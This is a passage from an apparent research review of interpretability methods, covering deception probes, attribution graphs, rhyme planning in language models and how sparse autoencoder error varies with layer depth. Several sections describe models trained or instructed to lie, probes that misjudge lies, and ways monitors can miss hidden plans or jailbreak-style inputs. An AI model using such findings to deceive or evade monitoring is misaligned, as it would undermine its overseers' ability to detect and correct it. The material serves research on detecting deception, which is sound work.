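Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed the truth direction separately for honest and lying prompts. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge around layer 9 (28% depth), and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The same happened when the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to do so, for example in the role of a salesperson. This could explain why some truth probes rank lies as more truthful than honest answers, since a late-layer probe trained on honest answers tracks the answer the model is about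 to give.

The truth direction also turned when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint, so the turning isn't specific to lying. To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. The heads with the largest effect were in layers 13–15, close to where Huan and colleagues found the lie being collected. Copying the top heads together changed the answers and turned the truth direction, while copying random heads did almost nothing. As Yang and colleagues note, this shows that the changed answers and the turning share a cause, but not that the turning produces the lie.

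*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's score and its causal effect can differ widely. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are therefore identical in every conversation with an ally and opposite in those with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations can't separate the two. At the last layer, a probe trained this way had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, which looks as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 from layer 4 (10% depth) onward.

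That perfect score is weak evidence about where the model computes its lie, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may just be reading a copy of it. In another version of the task, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Jayabahu tested this version on a Gemma 2 9B that was instructed, rather than trained, to deceive. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24 (57% depth). Steering the trained model along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model instructed to lie about a stated bit, steering at layer 32 with the worse probe changed the answers far more than steering with the better one.

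A high probe score at some layer means that the model computed the information at that layer or earlier, or copied it from the prompt. If the score is at chance a few layers earlier, the information probably became readable to the probe between those layers. To tell whether the information is about deception, researchers need test cases in which the truth, the instruction and the model's answer vary independently. Even then, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information to lie.

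## Planning: words chosen ahead, and the graphs that show it

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may represent a word before it writes the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits this planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" first. It is planning backward if a representation of "accountant" causes it to choose "an" over "a".

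Both parts are causal claims, so a probe can't establish them. Much of the causal evidence starts from attribution graphs, which trace how latents at different layers influence one another and the output.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates an MLP in two steps. From the MLP's input h, it computes a list of latent strengths z, most of them zero, and from that list it predicts the MLP's output:

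z = f(E h + b)

ŷ = D z + c

Each transcoder latent reads along one direction and writes along another, so researchers can calculate how strongly an early latent drives a later one. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

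Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

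This makes explanations shorter, because models often amplify the same signal at many layers in a row and a single CLT latent can represent the whole series. It also makes it harder to tell which layers a computation happens in. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents, while the CLT collapsed them into latents at layer 1. A CLT latent's layer number is the layer where it reads its input, but the computation it represents may be spread over many later layers.

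Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model and record which latents are active and how strongly each token attends to the others.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the CLT's prediction plus an error term, which is the real output minus the prediction at that layer and token.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their recorded values. All the connections between latents are then linear.
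4. Draw a node for every prompt token, active latent, error term and likely next token. The connection from one latent to another is the first latent's strength times the weight of the linear paths between them.
5. Remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

The error terms guarantee that the rebuilt model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the CLT is, so an exact match is no evidence for the explanation. The explanation's quality depends on how much of the influence comes from error nodes. These nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

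Two scores measure this. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt. Suppose the next word gets 80% of its input from one latent, that latent gets 80% of its input from prompt tokens, and error nodes supply the other 20% at each step. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a longer chain would lower it further.

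### How much the graphs capture

A stricter test leaves out the error terms and replaces every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and a CLT of 10 million latents. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so very easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

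The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the 30-million-latent CLT trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are averages over layers, so we can't tell from them whether the error is worst at any particular depth.

For one prompt, about how to reach patent examiners, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders. Single steps were about equally complete with both tools, but the CLT accounted for far more of the path from prompt to output, probably because its chains are shorter.

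Errors also build up over layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both the original model and the rebuilt one and compared how the change spread. One layer later, the two resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over more layers, the direction of the change drifted gradually and its size could be badly wrong. So a graph's connections are more trustworthy when they span a layer or two than when they span much of the model.

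*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter.

*Circuit Tracing* reports a failure that bears directly on safety. The researchers sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for malware that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The graph contained refusal latents where the answer begins, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. Ameisen and colleagues think this happened because the text is so unlike ordinary prompts. If so, a CLT may fail on the kind of input that attackers use, whichever layers the computation is in.

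The graphs also take attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copies the letter of the correct option but not how it selects that option, because that happens through attention.

### Rabbit, habit and green

The best-known planning result comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained candidate rhyme words at the newline token, before the second line began. Latents active at "it" fed into latents for the rhyming sound, which fed into latents for "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into latents at the end of the second line that promote writing "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at its end.

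When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" latents in the real model, it ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the latents for both words and added one for "green", repeating the intervention at one token after another. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

To see how general this was, the researchers added the latents for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases, often after rearranging the sentence. For instance, it continued a poem about falling rain with "And all the world is wet and green."

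The changes to the middle of the line are good evidence of backward planning, since a latent that only promoted the word "green" would have left the rest of the sentence unchanged. It is less clear how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the right latents.

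The experiment shows which token the plan sits at, but not much about its layer. Lindsey and colleagues' account gives no layer for the "rabbit" and "habit" latents, and a layer number from a CLT would show only where those latents read their input.

### Rhymes in open-weight models

Two studies of open-weight models do report specific layers. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", added 1.5 times that difference to a single token at a single layer, and checked which rhyme the model wrote. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from a prompt whose first line had a different rhyme, for example "fear" instead of "fright".

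Both studies intervened at the last word of the first line and at the newline after it. The table covers four of the larger models.

| Model | Changing the activation at the rhyme word | Changing the activation at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | Works, mostly in lower layers | Works in middle layers, including 20 and 27 (48% and 64% depth) |
| Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) | Works until about layer 30 (48%) | Works from about layer 30, best at layer 33 (53%) |
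| Qwen3 32B (64 layers) | Works across the layers | Almost no effect at any layer |
| Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | Works across the layers | Almost no effect at any layer |

Changing the model's rhyme by altering the activation at the rhyme word is weak evidence of planning. At an early layer, this is much like editing the prompt to end in another word, which would change the rhyme even in a model that selects it at the last moment. The newline is a better test, because it has no sound of its own and can influence the rhyme only if the model has moved information there.

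By that test, planning at the newline is rare. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui tested more than ten models, not including Gemma 2, and found it only in Gemma 3 27B. In that model, patching the newline at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48–78%), but steering gave the same pattern, succeeding 85–95% of the time across layers 30–40 (48–65% depth).

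In the other large models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, Ma and Rui's probes could also read the coming rhyme from the newline, and did so better than from the first few tokens of the second line. But patching the newline had almost no effect on what the models wrote. The newline may attend to the rhyme word and store a copy that no later step uses. A monitor built on these probes would therefore report a plan at a position that barely affects the output. Ma and Rui plot probe accuracy for every layer but describe the pattern only loosely, so the depth at which the rhyme becomes readable is less certain than the depth at which it affects the output.

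In Gemma 3 27B, attention transfers the rhyme information to the newline. Ma and Rui found five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 (45–48% depth) that attend from the newline to the rhyme word. Swapping the information these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole activation. Swapping MLP outputs at the newline never produced it. An attribution graph could show information arriving through those heads, but not why they attend to the rhyme word.

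When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at the newline in layer 27, two heads, in layers 30 and 31 (71% and 74% depth), carried the rhyme to later tokens. These heads accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. MLPs in layers 30–39 (71–93%) turned the rhyme into predictions of particular words. A Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 has a latent that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the newline after the first line. It is not active on the newline after the second line, where the model no longer needs a rhyme. A similar latent at layer 25 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B (78% depth) is active on the rhyming words but not the newline, which fits the failure of newline steering in Llama models. So in Gemma 2 9B, an SAE captures the rhyme at a depth where changing it alters the text.

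At the newline, these models may represent a sound more than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "light" or "night" specifically on one prompt, the share of lines ending in the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Planning a sound is a weaker form of planning than Claude's, in which the latents stood for individual words.

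Tests on two smaller models found no evidence of planning at the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered CLT latents in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). In one example, adding a latent raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Claude result. A July 2026 correction states that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models. The effect at the last token doesn't show planning, because the model is already predicting the rhyme word at that point.

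Jacopin also decoded the residual stream at each layer into words. In Gemma 2 2B, rhyme words appeared at layer 14 (54% depth) and remained until the output, while in Llama 3.2 1B they appeared around layers 11–14 (69–88%) and were gone by the last layer. The causal evidence on depth is too limited to use. Out of 10 couplets per condition, Gemma 2 2B rhymed two when run normally, none with layers 22–25 skipped, and eight with only layers 24–25 skipped.

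### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

The studies disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, deleted the first line and the second line's final word, and asked the model to supply the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had been leading towards it. When models were steered towards a different rhyme, the lines they wrote also led towards that rhyme.

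Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the latents for its rhyming sound and amplified those for another sound. Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so forward planning was present. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. In its attribution graphs, latents for "near the end of a line" became active late in the second line and made the model retrieve the rhyming sound from earlier in the text, which is closer to improvising than to planning the whole line.

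Neither result is conclusive. An average activation for "-ight" words may carry some of the meaning of "night" and "light" as well as their sound, so Maar and colleagues' steering could have produced the right rhyme by changing the line's topic. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme latents missed many of them, so their steering may have acted on too few to change the whole line.

Their evidence for planning over a single word is stronger. They studied sentences like the "accountant" example with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. Qwen3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". At the last token of the prompt, latents for the planned noun were already active. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely,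 even in the 4B and 8B models, which often failed the task. Amplifying random latents didn't have this effect. The planning latents had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because the model writes the more common article by default.

Hanna and Ameisen report the token at which these latents matter but not a causal effect for each layer. Evidence for the depth at which a word or rhyme represented in advance changes the text comes mainly from the two larger Gemma models, and it points to roughly 48–65% of the way through the layers. Both models come from one developer and were tested on the same task. Planning also increased with model size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so the negative results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

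### From planning a word to planning a deception

Choosing "rabbit" before writing a line of verse is very different from planning to mislead someone over a long conversation. Hanna and Ameisen mention deception as a reason to study planning, since a model that plans without writing its plan down could pursue a hidden goal unnoticed. But their experiments don't test for deceptive plans, and they report little complex planning of any kind in Qwen3. The rhyme experiments also don't show that a deceptive plan would sit at the same depth as a planned rhyme, or that a model would hold it in one place.

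Tracing such a plan would also be harder. Researchers can work backwards from the final word of a couplet, but a hidden goal may never produce a single token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a direction that stands for a broader action, such as refusing or making a particular suggestion. The graph would then depend on first finding the right direction, which would bring the same problems that deception probes have with new kinds of lies.

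The dictionary would also need suitable latents. Jacopin searched a 2.5-million-latent CLT for Gemma 2 2B and found separate latents for individual rhyme words. Programming and cooking are both common in training text, but the same search for latents specific to them returned only false positives, 1,883 for programming and 628 for cooking. If a CLT can lack latents for cooking, a graph without a deception latent is weak evidence that the model has no deceptive plan.

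## SAE reconstruction error at every layer of Gemma 2

Most of the SAE results so far come from one or two layers of a model, so they can't show whether SAEs work worse at some depths than at others. That comparison needs SAEs trained in the same way at every layer of one model. Lieberum and colleagues trained such a collection, Gemma Scope, on Google's Gemma 2 models. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure reconstruction error at all 68 layers of two models. Its results are the strongest evidence that SAEs work worse at mid-depth.

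### The Gemma Scope SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs on each layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. They also varied how many latents are active at once, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. The table gives the dictionary sizes for the residual stream, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Sizes at every layer | Sizes at selected layers only |
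|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,000 and 65,000 | 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19; four more sizes at layer 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,000 and 131,000 | 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31; four more sizes at layer 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | none | 16,000 and 131,000 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | none | 131,000 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |

Lieberum and colleagues judged their Gemma 2 SAEs by unexplained variance, which is the reconstruction error relative to always guessing the average activation, and by how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Unexplained variance was similar for attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss most. They suggest this is because a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of the residual stream.

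The chat version matters most for safety, but it has SAEs only at 21%, 48% and 74% depth. As a partial substitute, researchers can apply the base model's SAEs to the chat model. When Lieberum and colleagues did this on the chat model's own responses, the loss rose only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. They tentatively suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, an SAE could miss a chat-specific feature, perhaps one involved in refusal, and barely raise the average loss.

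### An error curve with a peak in the middle

Zaher and colleagues evaluated 844 residual-stream SAEs, 312 for Gemma 2 2B and 532 for Gemma 2 9B. They ran both base models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, and divided each token's squared reconstruction error by the squared length of its activation. They dropped the highest and lowest 5% of these values before averaging, because a few tokens have extreme values that would dominate the average.

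In both models, the error rises through the early layers, peaks at mid-depth, dips through the later middle layers, and then jumps in the final ones. The curve looks much the same on Wikipedia text. Allowing more latents to be active lowers the error at every layer but doesn't change the curve's shape. The shape also holds when the researchers measure the angle between each activation and its reconstruction instead of the squared error. The paper plots the curve but doesn't tabulate it, so the height of the mid-depth peak is less certain than its existence.

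Total error can also change with depth for reasons that have little to do with how well an SAE captures meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that one direction sometimes accounts for nearly all the variance in a model's activations, such as 96.2% in DINOv2-base, an image model. SAEs for that model left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside that direction.

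The share of variance along this direction can differ greatly between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer language model, it is 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer. An SAE that reconstructed this direction perfectly and missed a third of the remaining variance would have a total error of about 2% at layer 12 and 30% at the last layer.

Part of the jump in Gemma's final layers could have a similar cause, and a dominant direction could also distort the mid-depth peak. Zaher and colleagues did not remove such a direction before computing the error. Their angle check would not reveal the problem, because the angle stays small when the SAE copies a large component correctly, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

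### How much a larger dictionary helps

A high error matters less if a larger dictionary would fix it. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier found that an SAE's error falls predictably as its dictionary grows, but they fitted their formula at a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted it separately at every layer of both Gemma models. For a fixed number of active latents, the formula is

L = A · n^(−α) + B

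where L is the error and n is the number of latents. A sets the size of the part that a larger dictionary can reduce, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. B is the floor, the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. All three values depend on how many latents are active at once, and the main comparison between layers uses 50.

Small differences in α greatly change how much a larger dictionary reduces the error. Suppose B is 0 and the dictionary grows eightfold, the step between the two sizes available at every layer of Gemma 2 9B. This multiplies the error by 8^(−α), a cut of about 27% if α is 0.15 and about 10% if α is 0.05. Halving the error would take about 100 times as many latents with an α of 0.15, and about a million times as many with an α of 0.05.

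In both Gemma models, α is high at the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through, and is low again at the end. The peak is about 0.15, close to the 0.181 that OpenAI found in GPT-4 at the same relative depth. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, OpenAI happened to test one of the layers where larger dictionaries help most. In Gemma's middle layers, the error is higher than at the peak, and larger dictionaries reduce it more slowly.

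The values of α are less exact than they look, because most layers have only two dictionary sizes. That isn't enough to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues set B to 0 at every layer. This makes the estimated α too low wherever there is a floor. For example, suppose the error is 20%, the floor accounts for half of that, and the true α is 0.15. An eightfold larger dictionary would reduce the error to 17.3%, and a fit that ignores the floor would estimate α at 0.07.

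Three layers in each model have enough dictionary sizes to estimate the floor as well. In Gemma 2 2B, including a floor in the fit gave nearly the same α at all three layers, between 0.38 and 0.40, while the fit without a floor gave values between 0.12 and 0.23. So at least at those layers, a low α in the main results mostly reflects a high floor. A larger dictionary reduces the error above the floor about equally fast at all three layers, but that error is a smaller share of the total where the floor is high.

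### Flat dictionaries and curved activations

Zaher and colleagues attribute these differences to the shape of the activations. They propose that a layer's activations lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the thousands available, and that two properties of this surface make it harder for an SAE to reconstruct.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move along the surface. The Earth's surface has an intrinsic dimension of two, because a traveller can go north–south or east–west, even though the Earth sits in three-dimensional space. At the six layers where Zaher and colleagues estimated floors, the intrinsic dimension was about 15–26, while the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. The higher the intrinsic dimension, the more latents an SAE needs to cover the ways activations vary.

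Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat sheet that touches it. A flat sheet touching the Earth would be about 8 metres above the ground 10 kilometres from the point of contact, and about 800 metres above it at 100 kilometres. The gap grows with the square of the distance, so a flat approximation works well only near that point.

An SAE can only add up multiples of fixed directions, so the reconstructions that any one set of active latents can produce lie on a flat surface. If the activations lie on a curved surface, each set of latents fits well over only a short stretch, and the SAE has to switch to other latents as the activation moves along the curve.

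*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows this with SAEs trained on points from a circle. Different latents were active on different arcs of the circle, and adding latents kept lowering the training loss until the SAE had dozens.

Using many latents for one curved feature could leave fewer for rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data with one very common curved feature and many simple ones. The best allocation gave nearly all the latents to the curved feature, so the SAE found only 3 million features. Concepts that are rare in ordinary text would be among the last to get a latent. But when Michaud and colleagues trained real SAEs on points that also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. They leave open whether SAEs for language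 models waste latents in this way.

An SAE can also follow a curved surface more closely when more of its latents are active at once. For a surface with intrinsic dimension d, covering the flat directions and the ways the surface bends away from them can take up to d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. For d = 15, that is 135, far more than the 50 used in the main comparison.

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature the SAE doesn't capture sets a minimum reconstruction error. The later version of *The Geometric Wall* claims that larger dictionaries reduce this error only slowly over the sizes researchers can train. An earlier abstract went further, describing the error as unavoidable for any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold. That is too strong, because an SAE with unlimited latents could give every point on the surface its own latent. In practice nobody could train one, because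 halving the gaps between points that have their own latents on a 20-dimensional surface takes about a million times as many latents.

### Testing the geometric explanation

To estimate curvature, Zaher and colleagues took the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation and measured how much of their spread a flat sheet fails to capture, then repeated this with the 200 nearest. If the surface is curved, the flat sheet misses a larger share of the spread in the wider neighbourhood. They measured the geometry and the SAE error on different text, so quirks of particular tokens could not produce a match between the two.

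Curvature alone predicted α well. The researchers left out one layer at a time, fitted a line to the others, and used it to predict α at the missing layer. The R² was 0.87 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for Gemma 2 2B, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

This test is easy because neighbouring layers are so alike. A curve based only on a layer's depth could also do well by interpolating between the layers on either side. Zaher and colleagues therefore divided each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted each block from the others, leaving out one further layer on each side as a buffer. The table compares R² on the layers used for fitting with R² on the held-out blocks. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

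| Predictor of α | 2B: fitted layers | 2B: held-out blocks | 9B: fitted layers | 9B: held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

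The flexible spline has the best fit on the layers it was fitted to but fails on held-out blocks, where the two geometric measures together still predict well. A line fitted to curvature in Gemma 2 2B also predicted α in Gemma 2 9B with an R² of 0.92, and a line fitted in 9B predicted α in 2B with an R² of 0.97.

The comparison with depth gives geometry some advantage, because flexible curves often predict badly outside the range of their data, while the geometric predictors use measurements from the held-out layers. Other properties of a layer's activations might predict α as well if someone measured them there. When Zaher and colleagues removed the smooth trend with depth from α, geometry could not predict what remained. Depth also could not predict what remained after they removed the effect of geometry. The Gemma results alone can't fully separate the two explanations.

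These tests also concern α, and geometry is less closely linked to the error itself. Curvature rises through the early layers and then stays high, so it does not explain why the error dips after the middle. Intrinsic dimension peaks at mid-depth, as the error does, but it declines towards the output, where the error jumps. The geometric account therefore fits the mid-depth peak better than the rise at the end.

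### 150 artificial surfaces

In Gemma, intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Zaher and colleagues therefore created 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two independently. They started with flat sheets of 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space, left 13 flat as controls, and bent the rest by chosen amounts.

They trained SAEs of five sizes on each surface, from 256 to 4,096 latents, with exactly 32 latents active at a time and the same stopping rule. The table shows the share of the variation between surfaces that each property explained (R²). It covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 active latents are enough to follow the bending of surfaces with fewer dimensions.

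| Property of the surface | Speed at which larger dictionaries reduce the error | Error of the largest SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both together | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determines how quickly error falls as the dictionary grows, while curvature mainly determines how much error remains at the largest dictionary size. SAEs reconstructed the flat controls with errors below 0.002%. The experiment shows that curvature can cause reconstruction error when nothing else changes, which the Gemma results could not show.

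This also explains why curvature was the best predictor of α in Gemma, even though it hardly affects the speed of improvement on the artificial surfaces. The Gemma α came from a fit without a floor, and such a fit underestimates α when the floor is high.

Real activations may not resemble these artificial surfaces, which are smooth and have few dimensions. A language model's activation may instead be the sum of many separate features. In that case the curvature estimate could be high even without any bending, because a wider neighbourhood would include tokens with other features active, and a flat sheet would miss more of the spread. The estimate would still identify layers that are hard for an SAE to reconstruct, but the difficulty would come from the number of features, and a larger dictionary might help more than the geometric account suggests.

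### Uneven training

Lieberum and colleagues trained the larger SAEs on more text, but probably still too little. The SAEs with 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 65,000 or 131,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. OpenAI's researchers had found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE with n latents grows roughly as n^0.65. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16,000 latents, an SAE with 131,000 would need about 15 billion, roughly twice what it received, and one with a million would need about 60 billion, roughly four times what it received.

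An undertrained large SAE makes larger dictionaries look less useful than they are. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the 131,000-latent SAE had a higher error than the 16,000-latent one, which is impossible under the formula. Undertraining can't easily explain the whole pattern across layers, because the SAEs at every layer were trained the same way. It could still exaggerate the pattern if layers that are harder to reconstruct also need longer training.

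The estimated floors are more vulnerable to this problem because, at four of the six layers, Zaher and colleagues had only three dictionary sizes, including the badly undertrained million-latent one. In both models, the floors were higher at layers with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension, but three layers would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Zaher and colleagues themselves treat the floors as suggestive evidence.

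### Web text and safety

The error curve comes from tests of base models on ordinary text, with no harmful requests, refusals or lies. SAE performance depends on the text. Lieberum and colleagues found the smallest loss increase on mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, probably because they had trained the SAEs mainly on English. SAEs could perform even worse on jailbreaks written in unusual formats or other languages, but the layer where they perform worst may differ from the one for web text.

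Even at a layer with high reconstruction error, an SAE can contain latents that a safety researcher needs. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at 48% depth, had the highest estimated error floor of the three layers tested in that model. Tiwari and colleagues still found latents at this layer that affect true-or-false answers, and Maar and colleagues found one for a planned rhyme. Both teams looked for information they knew how to test for, so neither result shows what the SAE misses.

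### The same test in other models

Zaher and colleagues studied two models, both from the Gemma 2 family, and a mid-depth peak in reconstruction error may not be universal. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern in a transformer trained on medical records, with the worst reconstruction at layer 6 (of layers 0–9). But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that recovery dropped at layers 2–4, then gradually improved up to layer 27.

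Researchers could repeat the analysis in a model whose refusal behaviour they have already mapped. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 32-layer model that Zong and colleagues used as a recipient in their weight transplants. Two sizes at each layer are enough to estimate α in the same way. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, so it could supply error curves. It is poorly suited to measuring α because five of the models have only one dictionary size, and in the other two the larger dictionary also has twice as many active latents.

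Gemma Scope 2 is the best material for a test on chat models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders at every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They then adapted a second set to the chat version of each model by training it further on the chat model's responses. At most layers, the residual-stream SAEs have 16,000 or 256,000 latents. At four layers in each model, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, they come in four sizes, up to a million latents. Having four sizes would allow floor estimates at 20 layers across the base models and 20 across the chat versions, compared with six in Gemma 2.

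McDougall and colleagues do not report how the error in Gemma Scope 2 changes from layer to layer, so their results do not yet confirm or contradict the mid-depth peak. Ma and Rui changed the planned rhyme at layers 30–40 (48–65% depth) of the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, and researchers could use the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to measure the error at those layers on the same poems.

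## Other tests of fidelity name other worst layers

The mid-depth error peak in Gemma 2 comes from one measure, the average relative error on web text. Researchers have also run models with SAE reconstructions in place of the original activations, searched for activations that SAEs reconstruct poorly, and used latents to edit or explain a model. The worst layers differ from test to test, even when the SAEs are the same.

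### Certifying a model through its SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers run as usual. From this patched model they derived an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text. The limit holds with 95% probability for text from the same source:

original model's loss ≤ L + G + Δη + sampling margin

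L is the patched model's measured loss when it uses only latents that appeared in an earlier calibration run. G is the average change in loss that the SAE causes. η is the share of inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration run, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama 3. The sampling margin shrinks as the researchers test more text.

The certificate is informative if the limit is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3. It tests the SAE, because an SAE that destroys most of the model's predictions can't produce an informative limit. It doesn't guarantee that the patched model stays close to the original, because the formula takes the measured difference between them, G, as an input. It is also a poor way to estimate the original model's loss, since testing that model directly gives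 a tighter limit.

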